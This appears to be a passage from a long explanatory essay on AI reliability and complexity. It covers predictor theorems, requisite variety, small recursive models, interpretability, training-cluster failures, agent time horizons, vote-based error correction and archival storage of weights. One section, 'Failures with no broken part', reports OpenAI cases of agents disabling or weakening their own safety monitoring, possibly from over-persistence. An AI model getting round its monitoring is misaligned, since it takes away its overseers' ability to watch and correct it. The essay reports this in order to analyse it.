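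So there is no proof that a useful predictor has to be long, but Legg's short one is too slow to use. By the hundredth symbol it needs over 10⁶⁰ steps, because it tries every program of up to 100 bits. Extra complexity can save time because it can hold stored results. A trained network's weights, like the Clock's cam, store results that a short program would have to work out again.

The flipping argument also works for time, since flipping one bit takes almost no time. So an AI that can predict every process up to a certain length and running time can't be both much shorter and much faster than those processes. Legg thought the realistic case, where both the predictor and the process it predicts are limited, would be much harder to analyse.

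How much Legg's theorem matters also depends on whether anything in the world behaves like the flipping program. The weather doesn't change in response to a forecast, but a human opponent with a copy of a frozen AI could run it, see what it predicts, and do something else. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for an AI that has to outwit rivals than for one that studies proteins.

Even at full strength, the theorem would only make an AI's stored file longer. That wouldn't add parts that wear out, so under the series law it wouldn't make the AI more likely to fail.

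### Requisite variety

An AI that acts on the world also has to respond to what happens there. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication, formulated a law about how varied the responses need to be. Variety is the number of different states something can be in, usually measured in bits, so that each extra bit doubles the number. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the law as

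V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in what the controller is meant to keep steady. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, and is unrelated to Kolmogorov's K.

For example, the weather might leave a greenhouse between one and eight whole degrees too cold, which gives eight possible disturbances, or three bits. A heater with two settings, off and plus four degrees, has one bit of variety. If it turns on only when the shortfall is five degrees or more, the greenhouse will still end up one, two, three or four degrees too cold. These four possible outcomes amount to two bits, as the formula predicts. Only a heater with eight settings could always reach the target. But if a thick stone floor evened out the temperature so that only four shortfalls remained (K = 1),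 four settings would be enough.

If a controller responds in the same way to two disturbances that need different responses, it will get two different results. Ashby's law therefore requires at least as many responses as there are disturbances to cancel. It doesn't require as many parts, because quite a simple mechanism can have a large repertoire of responses. Ten switches have 1,024 combined settings, and a single dial can have hundreds.

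A designer can also reduce the variety required by adding buffering or by trying to control less. The Clock's designers did both, since a mountain steadies its temperature and it only has to keep the right time. A superintelligence can use buffering, but by definition it has to cope with nearly every domain, so its builders can't reduce V(D) much.

Conant and Ashby went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), arguing that the best and simplest controller has to act as a model of whatever it controls. They used "model" in a weak sense that requires only that the controller's responses correspond to the system's states, which a lookup table could achieve. But they drew the corollary that a brain has to learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to survive successfully and efficiently. This suggests that a designer doesn't have to supply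 all the variety, because a short program might be able to collect it from the world.

### Short recipes

The extreme case of a short recipe is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. At each step k it chooses the action

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−length(q))

The last sum covers every program q that could be the world, which means it would have produced exactly what the agent has seen so far and would go on to produce the future the agent is considering. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. The bracket adds up the rewards r from now until a final step m. The alternating maximums and sums average over what might happen, given that the agent makes the best choice at every later step.

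This definition fits on one line, yet Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, treat this kind of "Universal AI" as the endpoint of machine intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine what every possible program outputs, including those that stall. Legg's predictors face the same obstacle. Hutter also defined a computable version limited to programs of up to l bits and t steps, but it needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps for each action. For programs of 1,000 bits, 2ˡ has 302 digits. So a perfect agent can have a very short specification, but that doesn't help anyone build a simple one.

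Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered more practical evidence in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, which kept losing to general methods (search and learning) that made better use of growing computing power. He concluded that developers should write programs that can discover the world's complexity instead of trying to write it in by hand. The success of short training code such as Karpathy's fits this well. But Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, so his essay supports the view that the method for building a superintelligence can be simple, but not that the superintelligence itself can be.

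The Kolmogorov complexity of a model's weights is the length of the shortest program that produces them. If the developers fix the random seed, training is deterministic, so the weights can't be more complex than the training code, data and seed combined. For a language model, that limit is very high, because the data run to trillions of words. But DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 only by playing against itself, so in principle its weights are no more complex than the rules of the game, the training code and a seed. By this measure AlphaZero, one of the strongest Go players ever, is simple, even though its weights fill a large file.

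Anyone who kept only the recipe would have to repeat the training to get the player back. AlphaZero used about 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its training games, far more hardware than the finished weights need to run. Everything about Go can be worked out from its rules, but nobody has a short list of rules that gives the side effects of a drug or the law of Brazil. A general AI has to learn most of that from data.

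Recipes have also grown more elaborate as they have improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in capabilities. Better algorithms help anyone who wants a simpler AI, because the same ability needs fewer chips. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance is divided by about three to six each year. At that rate, after five years a developer would need between 1/243 and 1/7,776 of the original amount.

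But they also found that most of these savings come from many small changes rather than breakthroughs, so the software gets more intricate as the hardware shrinks. The gains also may not carry over to small systems. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs, or even harm them, and become valuable only at large scale. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

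### A model with seven million weights

A few researchers have tried making the finished model small too. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the best-known example, the Tiny Recursive Model. It is a single network with two layers and about seven million weights, and it works by revising its own answer.

The Tiny Recursive Model works from the question, its current answer, and some working notes in the form of numbers. It updates the notes six times and then updates the answer once. Three rounds of this make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. It therefore runs the same two layers up to 336 times for one puzzle, which in the Clock's terms is a great deal of motion from very few parts.

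Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three examples of a change to a coloured grid and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. These were the scores in October 2025, next to those of an earlier small model that it simplified and three large language models:

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
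| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with thinking | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The Tiny Recursive Model scored much higher than DeepSeek R1, which had about 96,000 times as many weights. It also found the shortest path through 85.3% of a set of hard mazes, and a version with five million weights solved 87.4% of very difficult Sudokus. Making the design more complicated usually lowered the score. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and halved the repetitions to match, the Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Using separate networks for the two kinds of update lowered it from 87.4% to 82.4%.

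These are impressive results for a network that learned Sudoku in under 36 hours on one graphics processor, but the model is extremely narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately for each kind of puzzle, and the version that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. It gives one fixed answer to each question and can't hold a conversation. Its small size may also have helped because there were only 1,000 original Sudokus to learn from, and a larger network can memorise a small set without learning the method. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspected this but had no theory to support it, and the same reason wouldn't apply to a general AI. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) simplifies the design further and describes several successors, including one that reasons probabilistically.

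The Tiny Recursive Model is good evidence that reasoning can be compact when it needs little knowledge, but storing knowledge takes space. The model's seven million 32-bit weights can hold at most 28 megabytes. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up more than 20 gigabytes even when compressed, so no training method could fit it into the model.

A developer could keep the network small and give it a library to consult. The whole system would be about as large as before and would depend on the library, but people can read and correct a library much more easily than a set of weights. The need to store facts is a better reason than Legg's theorem to expect a general superintelligence to be large, because it concerns facts people want to know rather than sequences nobody could compute.

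### What it costs to simplify a network

Size is only one kind of complexity, and researchers at OpenAI have measured what models lose when another kind is reduced. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron, a unit that combines several inputs into one number, had just a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, leaving what is called a circuit.

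One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network locates the opening mark and copies its type. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

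Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. They found that one model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held for a model that costs $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

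This kind of simplification makes a network easier to understand but requires more hardware, including pumps and chips, so a builder who wants the AI to last might not gain anything overall. The improvement in understanding does seem real, though. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

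### Are large networks unreadable?

The case for accepting that tradeoff assumes that ordinary networks are hopelessly tangled. For several years, most researchers thought that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated ones together, an idea called superposition. Several findings from late 2026 suggest that networks are much less tangled than researchers thought.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative signals are counted separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix several jobs turned out to be extending one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself" as well. In 2023, a project that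 Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes them respond. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responded to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the Bible because it contributed the name John in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent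 something related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tested how well short descriptions capture what neurons respond to in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a neuron's description, another AI could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron signals in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

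A model with readable neurons can still be too big for anyone to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read a single token's neurons in the largest model. AI systems can read them much faster, and Tigges and colleagues already use AI to write the descriptions, but people would then have to trust the AI.

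Large networks may turn out to be a little like the Clock, easier to understand part by part than as a whole. Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading groups, has for now shifted away from its long-term effort to understand models completely and towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to look inside them to see what they are doing.

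## Do today's AI systems fail more as they gain parts and steps?

A large model needs a lot of hardware, and people increasingly want to give it long tasks. By the series law, both should make it fail more often. AI companies and researchers have published enough figures to check this for the chips that train models and the agents that use them.

### Clusters that break every few hours

In 2024 Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 language models on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that work, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. Since 54 days is 1,296 hours, the mean time between unexpected failures was

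1,296 ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

About 78% of the failures came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU problems alone accounted for 58.7%. Yet the GPUs ran for about 21 million hours between them, so a typical GPU would stop the job only about once in ten years. The job failed much more often than that because training turns the GPUs into a series system, where they all work on the same step and have to share their results before starting the next one. With failures at this rate, the chance of getting through 54 days without one is e^−419, or about one in 10^182.

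Meta still spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training, because training could resume after a failure. Every so often, the training software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume. When a machine fails, the software swaps in another, loads the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since.

On average, each failure wastes half the time between checkpoints plus the time needed to restart. Suppose failures come every 186 minutes, the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and a restart takes ten. Each failure then wastes 25 minutes, or about 13% of the total time. If the software saved after every training step and restarted in five minutes, the loss would be less than 3%, even with the same number of failures.

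ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has come close to this. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. It stores the copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together and keeps tested spare machines running. If it can't quickly identify a faulty machine, it removes the whole group that might contain it and continues training. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training.

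A more recent job used about 32,000 GPUs and achieved 95% to 97%, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the job stopped about every 2.6 hours. Llama 3 had 3.8 unexpected interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, so the newer job failed only slightly more often even though it had twice as many GPUs. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes.

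The number of parts is a poor guide to failures when the quality of the parts also varies. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job 16 times as large would fail every half hour, but Llama 3's training job, which was that size, ran for about three hours at a time.

Checkpoints don't help much with a fault that nobody notices. Sometimes a chip miscalculates without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). One wrong result can spread to every machine when they share updates, and the next checkpoint may save the damage. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions of this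 general kind to only seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days.

The training code also changes while the job runs. Wan and colleagues found that 17.3% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform were deliberate restarts to adjust code or data. In one month of large jobs, 62 crashes happened because a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to touch. Users' own code caused 41 of these crashes, which better chips wouldn't have prevented.

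More hardware therefore means more failures, but they do little harm as long as the software can detect them and somebody keeps supplying working machines. Running a finished model is also easier than training one, because copies don't have to wait for each other. If one crashes, the others keep running.

### The half-life of an agent

An agent's steps can also form a series system. If the agent misreads a file in the first hour and never catches the error, the rest of the day's work may be wasted.

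The evaluator METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, however fast the AI works, and most of the tasks are in software. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

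The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results looked a lot like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the same constant hazard rate that engineers use for a single part. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

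S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Turning the formula around gives the longest task the agent can complete with probability p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.99, the logarithm is about 0.0145, and multiplying it by a 27-hour horizon (1,620 minutes) gives about 23 minutes. So an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less. METR (2026) points out that some work isn't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. For 98% reliability, the same formula gives a task length of about 47 minutes.

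Agents would need about six doublings to go from 99% reliability on 23-minute tasks to 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks. If the current pace continued and the model held, that would take about 22 months.

### Is the hazard rate really constant?

The main evidence for Ord's model was that it fitted METR's data about as well as a more complicated curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is within the margin of error. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter.

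People clearly didn't fit the model. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which seems to be a mistake.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data combined people of different abilities, which can produce the same pattern.

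In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the old formula. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a bearing that wears out. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two versions give very different results:

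| Chance of success | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

With k at 0.6, the agent does worse on short tasks than it would under a constant hazard, but better on very long ones. Its chance of completing a 270-hour task is about 6%, compared with 0.1%. Ord warned that METR's own curve fits slightly better still and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than this one. We can't tell from the data which is right.

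These curves could also suggest that the hazard falls when it does not. Suppose that agents have a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. They will complete 72% of the one-hour tasks and 56% of the two-hour tasks, while a single constant hazard matched to the one-hour result would predict 51% for the two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because the successes at longer lengths come mostly from the easier tasks, even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

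Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's kind of curve can never rule out a rising hazard, but found that repeated runs can reveal more. Under a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the hazard rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so both short runs are more likely to succeed than the long one. This comparison works for both easy and hard tasks, provided the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length.

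Zhao applied the test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data sets, the results for all five leading models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer one, three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Runs launched together can succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard appear to rise, so Zhao compared runs from different batches where possible.

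Even if failure rates rise with task length, the cause may be that errors accumulate as an agent works, or that long tasks are harder for an AI than their length suggests. Zhao argues that only experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths could distinguish the two.

The 23-minute figure is a rough guide at best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, which makes precise estimates in that range unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time would hardly change. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

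Time horizons are also shorter on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's own tests of judgment, AI models designed evaluations and METR staff considered none of them useful.

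### Agents that fix their own mistakes

Ord's original model suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes, but they have improved. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for the 2025 paper, they found that a newer model adapted much better after an error than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat whatever had just failed. Both still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

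Recovery doesn't have to change the shape of the curve. If an agent makes one potentially fatal mistake an hour and catches none, its hazard is one per hour. If it catches nine out of ten, its hazard falls to one per ten hours and its half-life is ten times longer, but the rate can still be constant. This fits Ord's 2026 finding that k had barely changed over the years, and that horizons had grown because the hazard fell at every stage of a task.

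The number of steps matters less than the number of mistakes that nobody catches. A person who writes and tests 100 small changes may well be more reliable than one who makes a single large change and never tests it. The same should be true of agents, as long as they can tell when a step has gone wrong.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme test of this idea so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks (255 moves).

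*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model from OpenAI. MAKER calls the model afresh for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The prompt leaves out all earlier moves, so a long history can't confuse the model.

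In tests, GPT-4.1 mini got about 0.22% of moves wrong. With one call per move, it would make its first mistake after about 450 moves on average, and would have about a one in 10^1003 chance of completing the puzzle. MAKER therefore samples each move several times and accepts an answer only when it leads every other by three votes.

To see how well this works, suppose that there is only one wrong answer, which comes up with probability e. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer three ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that puts the wrong one three ahead. The two sequences differ only in that three more of the votes are wrong instead of right, so the odds of choosing the wrong answer are

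(e / (1 − e))³

With e at 0.0022 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of an error on each move is about one in 93 million. Over a million moves the expected number of errors is 0.011, so the system has about a 99% chance of a perfect run. With a required lead of two votes, it would make about five errors. Each extra vote in the required lead allows a task roughly 450 times longer with the same expected number of errors, so long tasks need few votes.

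Meyerson and colleagues projected that the full run would cost about $3,500. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors but would have cost $9,400. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have cost only $1,700, even though it made more errors and needed more votes, but the researchers found the service that ran it less reliable. More voting inside the system would not have removed its dependence on that service.

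The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. When the researchers tested 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. This is a mild form of common-cause failure, since every vote came from the same weights.

The researchers dealt with it by having MAKER discard suspicious replies and ask again. When a reply ran past about 700 tokens, the model had usually become confused, and the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten. Bad formatting was also a warning sign. An earlier version tried to repair the formatting, but this let through more cases in which the first two votes were both wrong.

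### Why the steps must be checkable

MAKER needs a reliable way to compare answers, though it doesn't need an outside judge. Comparing Hanoi moves is easy because they either match or don't, but two good paragraphs of a legal brief will almost never match, so no answer would build up a lead. The right answer also has to be more common than any single wrong one, or more voting will only make a wrong answer more likely to win. The researchers could confirm this beforehand because they knew the correct move at every step, but nobody knows the correct steps in advance for a new scientific problem.

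The steps also have to be small. A call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right only about 11% of the time, and the cost of getting enough matching votes rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Somebody therefore has to divide the task into tiny pieces. In this experiment people supplied the strategy, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle without AI. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a long plan. Their early results in getting agents to break up large multiplications are promising, but they say it is still unclear which important tasks can't be divided this way.

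### Plain and elaborate scaffolds

We can't tell from the scores that Barbaste and colleagues collected how much a scaffold contributes, because the models differed too. MAKER allows a better comparison, at least for one puzzle, because the versions with and without voting use the same weights. The version with voting completed more than a million moves, while the plain version would probably fail within a thousand.

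Its success doesn't mean that all extra code helps. A new component can check the others or become one more thing that has to work. If a scaffold calls a tool 500 times and each call works 99.9% of the time, the chance that every call works is only 61%. Adding a little code to retry each failed call once raises that to 99.95%, if the failures are independent and the scaffold notices them. MAKER's discarded repair code, by contrast, was the more elaborate option and made things worse.

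Dividing work among several agents is harder to judge because the effect depends on how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a job, and each half is given to a fresh agent instead. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both succeed is still 50%. If it falls, with k at 0.6, each new agent repeats the risky early stage, and the chance drops to 40%. If it rises, with k at 1.5, fresh agents avoid the risky later stage, and the chance increases to 61%. Splitting a task without adding checks might therefore help or hurt, and people who build scaffolds can't yet tell which from METR's data because Zhao's question about the hazard is unsettled.

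### Failures with no broken part

All of these methods assume that a failure departs from the system's normal behavior, but some of the most worrying failures don't. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, the company described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

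This can happen without anything breaking. The chips can multiply correctly, the tools can respond, and the agent can complete every step it sets itself, while the whole system does something its owners never wanted. We can't predict such a case from a hazard rate for parts or steps, because no part or step has failed. We also can't tell from the 19 cases how often it happens, because we would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how many incidents nobody noticed.

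OpenAI said that the two monitoring cases might come from harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. If persistence is the cause, it will be awkward to fix, because an agent needs persistence to recover from its mistakes and complete a 27-hour task. But an agent that tries to get around every obstacle may also try to get around a safeguard.

Redundancy helps little here because every copy has the same flaw. Restarting from a checkpoint is no better, since it restores the same weights and therefore the same tendency.

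## Can an AI be kept unchanged for centuries?

A frozen model, whose weights never change, is the nearest thing in AI to a Roman arch. Owners who like the AI they have will want to restore the same weights. Storing them for 10,000 years looks feasible with glass that Microsoft has tested in a laboratory. Running the model for that long is much harder, and even if someone managed it, the AI might not be of much use by then.

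### Why weights don't wear out

A copy of a model's weights can be exact, whereas each copy of a bronze gear differs a little from the one before. The owners can check the weights with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. The chance that accidental damage, even to a single bit, would leave the fingerprint the same is about one in 10^77. If the fingerprint is wrong, the owners restore the file from another copy.

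A repair program can also fix several damaged copies of the file by comparing them. If three copies of a short stretch read 1011, 1001 and 1011, the program changes the third digit of the second copy to a 1, because the other two copies have a 1 there.

Voting among copies works just as well for a very large file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 12.5 trillion bits. Suppose each bit has a one in a billion chance (p) of flipping in a year. With three copies and a yearly vote, a bit comes out wrong only if it flips in at least two copies in the same year, which has a probability of about 3p².

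| What the owners do | Wrong bits to expect |
|---|---|
| Keep one copy | About 12,500 in the first year |
| Keep three copies and vote every year | One in 27,000 years |
| Keep five copies and vote every year | One in 8 trillion years |
| Keep three copies and first vote after 10,000 years | About 3,700 |

Most of the benefit comes from the yearly repair, as it did for the pair of machines with a good mechanic. The figures also depend on the copies failing independently. One fire could destroy all five copies if they are in the same building, and a bug in the repair program could ruin them all wherever they are.

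### Ten thousand years in glass

Somebody still has to run that vote every year and replace the disks and tapes, which last from a few years to a few decades. Microsoft's Project Silica set out to remove this chore by storing data in glass. A laser fires extremely short pulses into a glass plate, and each pulse changes how a tiny spot bends light. The spots form hundreds of layers, which a microscope can read.

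The latest results appeared in the journal Nature in February 2026. Allison, Anderson and colleagues, in *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, reported storing 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 centimetres square and two millimetres thick. That plate was fused silica, a pure glass that few suppliers make. They also wrote data in borosilicate, a cheaper and more ordinary glass. Dumé (2026), in *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*, compares the two, and Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, a talk by the project's research director, gives the capacity of the cheaper one:

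| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one plate | 4.8 terabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Layers | 301 | 258 |
| Writing speed, in megabits per second | 25.6 | 18.4 |
| Time to write Kimi K3's weights | 5.6 days | 7.9 days |

One of the largest open models would therefore fit on a single plate of the cheaper glass. The team also reached 65.9 megabits per second by writing with four beams at once, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026). At that speed, writing Kimi K3 would take just over two days.

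The estimated lifetime comes from heating tests. Heat predictably speeds up the changes that erase the spots, so researchers can use a short test at a high temperature to estimate how long the data would last at a lower one. They repeatedly heated plates to 500 °C and calculated that the data would survive 10,000 years at 290 °C, and presumably longer at room temperature. As Nature Asia points out, this estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. It also assumes that no other process destroys the data at lower temperatures, which nobody can test directly. Still, plates stored on a shelf would be far cooler than 290 °C, which leaves a large margin.

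Dumé quotes Black's remark that archives need media that can survive "benign neglect", and in that respect the plate is more passive than anything in the Clock. But Black's design uses machine learning to decode the microscope images, so people who found the plate in 1,000 years would need a trained model to recover the one stored on it. The owners would have to leave the decoder, or instructions for building one, in some simpler form. The system is also not yet for sale. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black described the laser as the only obstacle to a commercial version.

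### What the glass leaves out

Anthropic already treats storing a model and running it as separate problems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, and described this as a low-cost step. It did not promise to keep them all running, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but has kept it available to paying users, without committing to do the same for others.

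To run, a stored model needs chips, electricity, software that can operate the chips, and people who know how to put these together. The people's knowledge may be the hardest part to preserve. In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because few records had survived and most of the experienced staff had left. The new material didn't work properly until engineers discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity, which the first makers hadn't known was important.

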